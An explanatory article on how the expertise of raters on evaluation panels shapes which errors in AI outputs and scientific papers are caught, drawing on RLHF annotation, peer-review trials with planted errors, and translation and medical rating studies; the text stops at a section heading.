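# How the mix of specialists, generalists and methodologists on a rating panel affects which AI errors are caught

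## What is an evaluator panel, and what counts as catching an error?

An evaluator panel is a group of people, called raters, whose judgements of the same piece of work are combined into one result. Scientific journals use panels to review papers, and AI companies use them to grade what their models write. The choice of raters matters because they can report only the errors they can recognise. A physician and a statistician may well find different errors in the same answer about a drug, and the panel will miss any error that none of its raters can recognise.

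### Who rates model outputs, and why

Developers have people grade a new model's answers before release to find faults and compare the model with its predecessor. Researchers also need raters for benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark about cultural and linguistic mistakes, two native speakers independently marked every passage in a model's answer that they thought was wrong, explained why, and graded how serious it was. Each then checked what the other had marked. Three researchers on the project did similar work for *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), because they judged the task too complex for crowd workers (people hired online for short rating tasks, often with little screening).

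The other large use of raters is in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and show raters two or more of its answers to the same prompt. The raters say which answer is better, and if several raters have judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts so that it can score answers no person has read. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the first model produce high-scoring answers more often. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the procedure in much this way. RLHF is now one of several components of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. AI models also now supply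 many of the ratings, though they have not replaced people.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open RLHF dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which over 6,400 raters judged more than 40,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters on each pair. Raters compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not consult a language model. Science questions went only to people with a relevant degree, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. The team did not select any group of raters for their training in statistics or study design.

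A preference gives less information about errors than an error report does. A rater who notices a false statement in the better-written of two answers may still choose that answer, and the choice alone doesn't show that the rater caught the error.

### Three kinds of rater

A domain specialist is a rater with training in the subject of the output, such as a physician for a medical answer or a professional translator for a translation. A methodologist has training in how people draw conclusions from evidence, whatever the subject; a statistician is the usual example. A generalist reads carefully but has no special training in the subject or in methods. Many crowd workers are generalists, but so is a diligent editor who can spend an afternoon on one page. The editor shouldn't be judged by what crowd workers miss.

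One person can be two kinds of evaluator. An epidemiologist who rates an answer about vaccine trials is both a domain specialist and a methodologist. The label also depends on the text, so a cardiologist is a domain specialist on heart failure but a generalist on contract law. The three researchers who marked errors for *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* had long experience with text-generation systems, but that experience does not make them specialists in the subjects of the generated texts.

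### What a rater needs in order to see an error

A rater can object to an answer that contains no error. Coyne distinguishes several jobs that raters might be doing. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers, or decide, as representatives of the public, how the system should behave. The word "error" fits best when raters supply evidence about facts, because whether an answer is factually right doesn't depend on who is on the panel. If two raters disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, it is quite possible that neither has missed anything. Coyne argues that expertise should guide the choice of raters for factual questions, whereas a panel that speaks for the public should be representative of it. In practice these jobs overlap, because developers often ask for a single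 verdict on truth, helpfulness and harm.

Researchers usually classify factual errors by what is wrong with the answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 error patterns developed with practising scientists, including self-contradiction, wrong details, invented citations and missing content. For questions about panels, it is more useful to classify errors by what a rater needs in order to notice them.

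Suppose that someone asks a model about their mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has arthritis in her knees. Would ibuprofen help, and is it safe for her? Here is an invented answer with four errors in it:

> Ibuprofen is a good choice for arthritis of the knee. It blocks only the COX-2 enzyme, so it does not irritate the stomach. In one study, 120 patients took it every day for six weeks. At the end, 80 had less pain and 50 had no change. This shows that ibuprofen relieved the pain of most patients who took it. Your mother can buy it without a prescription.

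The patient numbers do not add up, since 80 and 50 make 130. Like a self-contradiction, this error can be found from the text alone, without knowing medicine or statistics. Any of the three kinds of rater could catch it if they stopped to do the sum.

The sentence about COX-2 is false, but a rater needs subject knowledge to see that. Ibuprofen also blocks COX-1, an enzyme that helps to protect the stomach lining. A pharmacist or physician will probably notice the error. A generalist who has read the leaflet in the packet may doubt the part about the stomach, but most people, including statisticians, will read the sentence as ordinary pharmacology. Nothing else in the answer suggests that it is wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a similar real case. A system took "BVI noise", which means the noise of blade vortex interaction, to refer to a "boundary value problem" and built a coherent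 explanation on the wrong term.

Recognizing the flaw in the step from "most patients had less pain" to "ibuprofen relieved the pain" takes knowledge of inference or study design. The study had no group of patients who went without the drug. Arthritis pain comes and goes, and people are more likely to join a study when theirs is bad, so some of the 80 would have improved anyway. A methodologist looks for a comparison group out of habit. A physician could also notice that it's missing, but may overlook this because people pay less attention to a bad argument when they know its conclusion is true. Better trials have shown that ibuprofen does relieve arthritis pain.

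The answer's most dangerous error is an omission. It never mentions warfarin, which raises the risk of serious bleeding when taken with ibuprofen. To notice an omission, a rater needs some idea of what a full answer would contain. The pharmacist has this knowledge. A generalist who rereads the question may see that the answer ignores half of it, without knowing that this half could put someone in hospital. The methodologist is better placed to notice missing details about method, such as the size of a study.

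Martin-Boyle and colleagues likewise distinguish incorrect answers from incomplete ones, because an answer can be one without being the other, and because wrong statements need to be checked and corrected, while gaps need to be filled with more information from the source.

### Counting catches and false alarms

To score a rater, someone has to know where the errors are. The cleanest way is to plant them. Suppose that an experimenter takes 100 statements, puts an error into 20 of them, and asks a rater to report every error. The result might look like this:

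| | Rater reports an error | Rater reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement contains an error | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Statement is sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the rater reports, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound statements that the rater reports as errors, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone; for example, a rater who reports every statement has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. The share of correct verdicts is also a poor summary, because a rater who reports nothing would be right about 80 statements out of 100. Even a modest false alarm rate can waste effort when most statements are sound. Here, 8 of the rater's 22 reports would lead someone to try to correct a sound statement.

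In the strict sense, a catch is a report that identifies the actual error. A rater who marks the ibuprofen answer down without explanation might have noticed the wrong sum or might have disliked the tone. A rater who objects that the study has no citation has found the right passage but missed the lack of a comparison group. Studies that count a low overall score as a catch will tend to get higher detection rates from the same raters.

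Nobody has a full list of the errors in real model outputs, so the denominator of a detection rate is uncertain. The cross-checking in *JuICE* can remove false alarms, but it cannot add an error that both native speakers missed. Partly for this reason, the team also had AI models mark errors and asked both speakers to check them. Errors that both the speakers and the models miss are not counted, so a detection rate calculated from the known errors will usually be too high.

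### Why agreement is not accuracy

Since true errors are hard to count, many projects report how far their raters agree. Raw agreement is easy to inflate, because two raters who both approve nearly everything will match most of the time by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

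Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two raters who each put 95% of items in one category and 5% in another. They would match on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance. Ratings of good models are similarly lopsided because most of what the models write is correct. The three domain experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of their labels but still had low kappas.

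Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can still be high when raters miss the same errors. If two pharmacists rate the earlier set of 100 statements with 20 planted errors, and each reports the same 10 errors and nothing else, their kappa is 1 but they miss half the errors. If instead a pharmacist reports 10 of the errors and a statistician reports the other 10, again with no false alarms, they agree only on the 80 sound statements. Each reports 10% of statements, so chance agreement is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about −0.11. This would usually be read as poor agreement, even though the pair found all 20 errors.

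Both cases are extreme, and real pairs will fall between them. But annotation researchers have long known the problem. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that uniform groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases they have in common. Discarding some ratings or items can raise measured agreement further. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, and credit it partly to removing outlying ratings and the items on which raters differed most.

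Agreement is still worth measuring among raters with the same expertise. If two pharmacists give opposite verdicts on the COX-2 sentence, one of them is wrong or the instructions are unclear. But that is only true if the raters are interchangeable. On a panel that deliberately mixes pharmacists and statisticians, members can disagree because each has noticed something real.

### The detection matrix

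A single detection rate per rater hides the differences that matter for choosing a panel. A table with a row for each kind of rater and a column for each error brings them out. Each cell holds the probability that a rater of that kind reports that error. This is the detection matrix, and for the ibuprofen answer it might look as follows, with invented figures:

| | Wrong sum | COX-2 claim | No comparison group | No warfarin warning |
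|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pharmacist (domain specialist) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Statistician (methodologist) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Averaged across the four columns, the pharmacist finds about 68% of the errors, the statistician 50% and the generalist 28%. But a panel of only pharmacists could overlook the missing comparison group, which each pharmacist has only a 40% chance of reporting. The averages are also a fair comparison only if the four errors are equally common. If a model rarely gets a drug fact wrong but often draws causal conclusions from weak studies, the statistician becomes more valuable than the pharmacist, so the best panel for one model may not be the best for its successor.

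Each row of the matrix needs a false alarm rate beside it, because raters who report more of everything will look good in every column. The columns count an arithmetic slip and a missing bleeding warning equally, so they have to be weighted to reflect harm. The panel's final report also depends on the pooling rule, such as a majority vote or acting on any single report. Each cell gives the chance that a single rater catches an error, so the matrix doesn't show whether two pharmacists tend to miss the same errors. If they do, a second pharmacist adds less than one would expect from the individual rates.

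## How many errors does one qualified reviewer find, and how far do reviewers agree?

The best figures for a real detection matrix come from medical journals, which have several times sent papers with planted errors to hundreds of qualified reviewers. No AI model wrote the papers, so the results are only a rough guide to how well people check model outputs.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998 Godlee et al. took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The trial mainly tested the effects of anonymity, so some reviewers did not know who had written the paper and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

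Also in 1998, Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript whose conclusions did not follow from its results. 68% of reviewers did not notice, according to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011) in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. Missing this error is worse than missing most others, because a reader who trusts the conclusions will be misled even if every number in the paper is right.

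Editors have some idea which reviewers are good at finding errors. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* score each review for quality, and Lippert and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.53 between those scores and reviewers' success in finding planted errors. Choosing highly rated reviewers should therefore help, but the scores explain only about 28% of the variation in how many errors reviewers find.

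The largest of the trials also took place at the *BMJ*. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers over the course of the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of them. They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*. Houghton also gives a standard deviation of almost two for the major errors, so finding anywhere from one to four was ordinary.

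How often reviewers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers tended to miss errors about the study's context. Randomisation is a standard item to check, and the relevant passage is easy to find. A reviewer has to compare the paper with something outside it, such as earlier research on the same question, to judge its context. That probably makes errors of context harder to find, much as the missing warfarin warning is harder to find than a wrong sum.

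The same error can be easier or harder to catch depending on the text around it. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference and gave higher scores for method to the version with the positive result, although the methods were identical. Raters of AI outputs may well be similarly lenient towards an answer whose conclusion they like.

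### What training changed

Schroter's trial also tested whether reviewers can learn to find more errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a workshop, another used a self-taught package, and a control group had no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. All the reviewers assessed one paper before the training, a second soon after it and a third about six months later.

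On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the control group. The overall average of 2.71 for that paper therefore overstates how many errors untrained reviewers find. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%), which was reasonable for a paper with nine major errors. Six months later, the trained reviewers' advantage in finding errors was no longer apparent. The self-taught group also wrote slightly better reviews at first, scoring 2.85 against 2.56 for the control group, but the difference was too small to matter to an editor and did not last.

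A gain of about one error in nine is worthwhile if it takes little effort, and the training did not make reviews take longer. Trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. Other trials have not found a more effective course. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools five comparisons from four trials, including Schroter's, and finds no overall effect on the quality of reports, although results varied widely between trials.

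The averages from all these trials count the errors caught but not the false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, reports the same limitation. Detection rates also depend heavily on the choice of errors. AI models found the benchmark's original errors so easily that the test could not distinguish good systems from bad ones, and making harder errors required deleting important passages from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Likewise, the 30% detection rate at the *BMJ* would have been higher if Schroter's team had chosen easier errors.

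### Did reviewers see more than they wrote down?

A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a *BMJ* paper that contained eight planted errors, almost certainly the one from Godlee's trial. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls naming three fatal flaws, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering a fuller list, which they did not ask for. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers also wrote a quick paragraph recommending rejection and returned to their other work.

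This is a fair objection, since a report records what a reviewer chose to write, not everything they noticed. However, if all three flaws were among the planted eight, Greenhalgh's deliberately short report still listed more of them than the average reviewer did. The letter also repeats a claim by Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, that no reviewer found more than five of the eight. Among hundreds of reviewers, at least a few probably worked through the whole paper.

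Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection listed more errors than reviewers who wanted the paper revised. This is a better test of whether early stopping was the main cause of the low counts. If it were, those who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors, because they had a reason to stop early, while the others had a reason to list everything that needed fixing.

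Even so, the rejecters may not have written down every error they saw. They may just have been better at finding errors. Most reviewers of the second paper were rejecters, so the average reviewer probably noticed more than three of the nine major errors, though how many more is unknown. Early stopping explains little about the errors the other reviewers left out, and those reviewers would have let a badly flawed paper through.

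Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. The participants did not have to make a recommendation, which removed a reason to stop searching early. The study contained 39 known discrepancies, none of them planted. One table, for example, gave the change from 1546 to 1539 as −29.3 instead of −7.

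Participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. Most participants (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. These errors resemble the wrong sum in the ibuprofen answer, which any kind of rater could catch. Many participants seem not to have looked properly, because only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Others said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about what the results meant.

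The 95% figure shouldn't be taken as a miss rate for journal reviewers, because half the participants were medical students and the median reported time was 20 minutes. But even participants who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Cole's team knew of only 37 discrepancies after prolonged study of the paper, and the participants found the other two.

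### How far reviewers agree

Nobody has a list of the errors in an ordinary submission, but an editor can see whether two reviewers reach the same verdict. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, averaged 0.17, not far above chance.

Bornmann and colleagues measured agreement on numerical ratings with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between ratings of the same manuscript. The average was 0.34. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, perhaps because small studies are more likely to get published when agreement is high. If so, the true average is lower.

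*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes that agreement is this poor, because kappa can be low when one verdict dominates. It applies a different version of kappa to data from the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* and finds that the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance. They did not agree about rejection, the verdict most likely to depend on whether a reviewer has noticed a serious fault.

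The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured agreement more directly. In 2014 and 2021, they gave some submissions to two committees that worked independently. The 2014 figures below come from *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment.

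| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Total papers | 166 | 882 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Overall, the committees still agreed more often than chance would predict, since most submissions were rejected and they agreed on many of the rejections. Had they accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39% of papers in 2014 and 35% in 2021. Kappa was 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, higher than the average for journal reviewers, partly because each committee's decision already combined several reviews.

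Nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It uses the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another machine learning conference. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, the simulated committees agreed more often than the real ones had, so the true rate of disagreement may be a little higher.

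*APRES* (2026) compares the decisions of AI reviewers with the two NeurIPS results and finds that the language models disagree with each other less than the human committees did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because models may miss the same errors, just as two pharmacists may.

Single grant reviews are no more reliable than journal reviews. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of around 0.2 for one reviewer's rating, with two studies reporting higher agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many reviewers each application would need:

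$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of one review and $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ reviews. For $r_k$ to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funder with the most reliable reviews would need 8 reviewers per application, and the funder with the least reliable would need 14. The funders actually averaged between three and five.

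### Noise, or different faults?

The formula treats disagreement as noise, which averages out as reviewers are added. But suppose one reviewer gives a trial a low score because its randomisation is biased, while three others give it high scores because they did not notice the bias. Adding more reviewers like those three will make the average more stable without correcting it. The editor should check the complaint about randomisation and, if it is correct, act on it.

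If reviewers disagree because their judgements are noisy, an editor needs more reviews of the same kind or clearer criteria. If they disagree because they see different faults, the editor should choose reviewers with different training, perhaps including a statistician, and read what each one found. Bornmann and colleagues cite John Bailar, who thought very high agreement was a sign of redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement may show that a panel covers a wide range of informed views.

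Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' habitual strictness or leniency explains little of their disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers account for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing these habits would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depends on the application, or on how a particular reviewer responds to it. We would expect this if reviewers noticed different faults, but also if the same reviewer would give a different score on another day.

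Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. The team had expected them to agree more. Experts may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most difficult applications. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the data cannot show whether either explanation is right.

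When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked chairs at NeurIPS 2021 why committees had reached different decisions on the same paper, their explanations included borderline papers, differing values, and flaws that only one committee had found. A third committee could decide either way on a borderline paper, so disagreement there is noise. Committees with different values may both have read the paper correctly. But if only one committee found a real flaw, the other missed an error, and a vote between them would be a poor way to decide.

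If most disagreements were due to missed flaws, they should shrink once reviewers read each other's reports. Huang cites an analysis of ICLR by Kargaran and colleagues, in which disagreement fell by only about 9–10% after authors replied and reviewers saw one another's comments. This suggests that missed flaws are a minor cause of disagreement at ICLR, although some reviewers may not have bothered to change their scores and others may have changed theirs just to fit in.

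Two reviewers who report different errors may still have the same expertise. The *BMJ* reviewers found fewer than a third of the major errors on average, so two people with the same training will often report different ones by chance. A difference in expertise would show up as a pattern across many papers, with statisticians repeatedly catching errors that clinicians miss, or the reverse. Scores and verdicts cannot show this pattern, and Bornmann and colleagues found very few studies that had compared the content of reviewers' comments. The clearest way to look for it is to give the same flawed work to people with different training and compare the errors each group reports.

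## What do domain specialists catch that other raters miss?

Researchers have compared specialists with other raters most thoroughly in machine translation. The specialists are professional translators, and most of the text they rate comes from AI systems, so the findings apply more easily to other model outputs than findings about journal reviewers do. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, so their scores don't show how good machine translation is today, but they do show how much a text's rating can depend on the rater.

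### How translators score errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for judging translations that came out of two EU research projects in the 2010s. Raters mark the errors first, and the score is calculated from them. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted MQM for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*.

In their version, the rater works through a document one segment at a time (usually a sentence) with the rest of the document in view. The rater highlights each error and categorises it as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (such as currency formats). The rater also grades each error as major (a real mistake in translation or grammar), minor (a small imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste). If a segment has more than five errors, the rater marks the worst five. If it is too garbled to analyse, the rater labels the whole segment a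 "non-translation".

Each major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, each minor error adds 1, and neutral errors add nothing. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1 because they are easy to fix and do not change the meaning. A non-translation adds 25. The segment's final score is the total averaged over its raters, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart.

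Suppose an American newspaper writes "The committee tabled the proposal, officials said", and a system translates this into German as "Der Ausschuss legte den Vorschlag vor sagten Beamte." In American English, to table a proposal is to postpone it, but the German means that the committee submitted it. The German also needs a comma before "sagten". A translator would mark a major mistranslation (5 points) and a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total error score of 5.1. Someone who read only the German would see an ordinary sentence with a missing comma, and might give it 0.1.

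### Translators and crowd workers on the same text

Freitag's team took news translations from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), mixed the output of leading systems with human translations, and hid which was which. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors with MQM. Six other translators gave every segment a single score from 0 to 6, and crowd workers used the same scale. Comparing the last two groups is the best test here of what expertise adds, because both answered the same question.

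These are some of the average scores for translations from English into German:

| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6, higher is better) | Translators (0–6, higher is better) | Translators using MQM (0–25, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
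| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers scored the second human translation and the best machine only 0.09 points apart, while the translators scored them 0.95 apart. From Chinese into English, the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The translators ranked both human translations above every machine, and ranked the machine that the crowd workers had ranked first seventh.

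WMT's official ranking for Chinese to English was even further from the translators' ranking. Crowd workers produced it by comparing each translation with a human one, without seeing the Chinese. They ranked the only other human translation last of nine. Most programs that score translations automatically matched the MQM ranking better than these crowd workers did.

Crowd workers did not mark errors, so the study cannot show directly which ones they missed. Mistranslations are the most likely. They were the most common error in both language pairs and accounted for most of the major errors. In English to German, machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points as human translations for mistranslation, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. A rater who judged mainly by how well the German read would therefore have seen a much smaller gap between human and machine translations.

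Crowd workers also seem to have marked down good translations. They scored the human paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could, below the best machine system, whereas the translators scored it above all the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, knowing how to translate keeps raters from penalizing good translations as well as from missing errors.

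Expertise may not explain the whole difference, since care and practice could also have contributed. If many crowd workers had clicked on 5 without reading closely, every translation would have scored about 5, which is roughly what happened. Translators cost more to hire, and people may work more carefully when they are better paid. Each translator also rated about 7,000 English–German segments, including all ten versions of the same documents, while the average crowd worker rated about 50. The translators gave each segment three ratings and the crowd workers gave it one, but this should matter little when the averages cover 1,418 segments.

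The two groups of translators had the same expertise but different instructions. They ranked the systems in nearly the same order, although their scores for individual segments matched only moderately. Marking errors therefore changed which sentences the translators faulted more than which systems they preferred. Crowd workers did not try MQM, which might have helped them too because it requires raters to identify specific errors.

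Treating translators' ratings as the truth is also somewhat circular, since professional translators wrote the human translations that ranked first. The raters may share the writers' taste. Marking specific errors makes this less of a worry, but translators still decide what counts as an error.

### How claims of human parity changed

In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored both, and their scores showed no significant difference. Toral, Castilho and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), with two professional translators and three language technology researchers as raters. The researchers were native Chinese speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. All five raters saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences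 around it, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations.

Both groups ranked the human translation first. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the translators placed it 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's system, and the researchers placed it only 0.38 points ahead. Only the translators' preference was statistically significant, even though the researchers supplied more comparisons. The translators also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13), though both figures are low.

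Everyone got the same instructions, and the researchers were unlikely to be careless, so this comparison is better evidence that expertise helps than a comparison with crowd workers would be. But it included only five people. One of the two translators was a native English speaker and none of the researchers were, so a better feel for English may explain part of the difference.

Some of the apparent parity also came from easy test material rather than from the raters. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On these sentences, the five raters together put Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translation, though the difference was not significant.

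Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, report the same five-person experiment, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it. They also add a new test in which the raters, all professional translators, chose whether Microsoft's version or the human one better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. When they saw single sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a significant difference.

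Professional translators also failed to distinguish machine translation from human translation when they saw only one sentence. In one article, the system called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the second. A reader who sees both sentences knows that something is wrong, but someone who sees only the second may think that "Python Cultural Festival" is the real name of the Hong Kong event, especially if they cannot check the Chinese.

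Omissions are even harder to notice without the source. Läubli and colleagues ordered another human translation from an agency, which edited it heavily to make the English flow. A bilingual member of the team classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The edited translation omitted some meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine.

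Translators who compared the two human versions of whole articles against the Chinese judged the first more accurate 64% of the time and the edited one 27%. Native English revisers, who judged only the English, had no significant preference and if anything leaned towards the edited version. The researchers had asked them only about fluency, and they could not have told from the English alone what was missing.

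In 2019, WMT's organisers began using only texts in their original language and letting raters see the surrounding document. A Czech system that had beaten a human translation under the old rules then scored significantly below a human translation.

### Physicians and lay readers

Comparisons in medicine are closer to how people use AI models now, but they control less well for differences other than expertise. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), three models released in 2025 each answered 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

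The physicians' ratings of the three models differed most on criteria that drew on their medical training, especially completeness. They rated ChatGPT's answers 4.19 out of 5 for completeness, against 3.24 for Claude's and 2.98 for Gemini's, though the team had capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score. For medical accuracy, the scores were 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49. All three models scored between 4.0 and 4.1 for logical consistency, which takes less medical knowledge to judge.

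The lay ratings in Afolabi and colleagues' study only partly fit the paper's description of them as uniformly favourable, with little separation between models. Lay people rated ChatGPT above Gemini for giving clear steps to take (4.36 against 3.65), a larger gap than the physicians saw in accuracy, but rated Gemini above ChatGPT for ease of understanding (4.20 against 3.83). They trusted ChatGPT and Claude almost equally (3.98 and 3.91), although the physicians thought ChatGPT clearly more accurate.

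The study asked the lay people whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, but not whether it was medically accurate, and a wrong answer can easily sound reliable and believable. Because the two groups had different questions as well as different training, the study cannot show how much of the difference in their ratings is due to expertise. It does suggest that a high trust score from lay people is poor evidence that an answer is accurate.

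The physicians were not especially consistent either. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.49, about the same as the 0.50 for lay people, though the lay average included twice as many raters. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these figures gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician, similar to that of a single grant review, and 0.09 for one lay person.

Part of the reason may be that "physician" is a broad label. The five physicians worked in fields including general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics, but the questions were a random sample from a forum where people ask about anything. One came from a woman with gynaecological symptoms. A radiologist knows far more about such symptoms than most people do, but may still miss what a gynaecologist would notice.

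*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* comes closer to measuring missed errors, because physicians had already labelled each AI answer as high or low accuracy. The 300 participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers on a health website. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice in them.

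The experts in the study were biased too, and tended to find AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers. This preference was sometimes right, since some of the AI answers were accurate, but a general preference doesn't help anyone pick out the bad ones. Physicians supplied the accuracy labels, so they can evidently tell good answers from bad when that is their task. An expert who is asked for an overall impression may not check each claim in the same way.

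### Scientists on answers about their own papers

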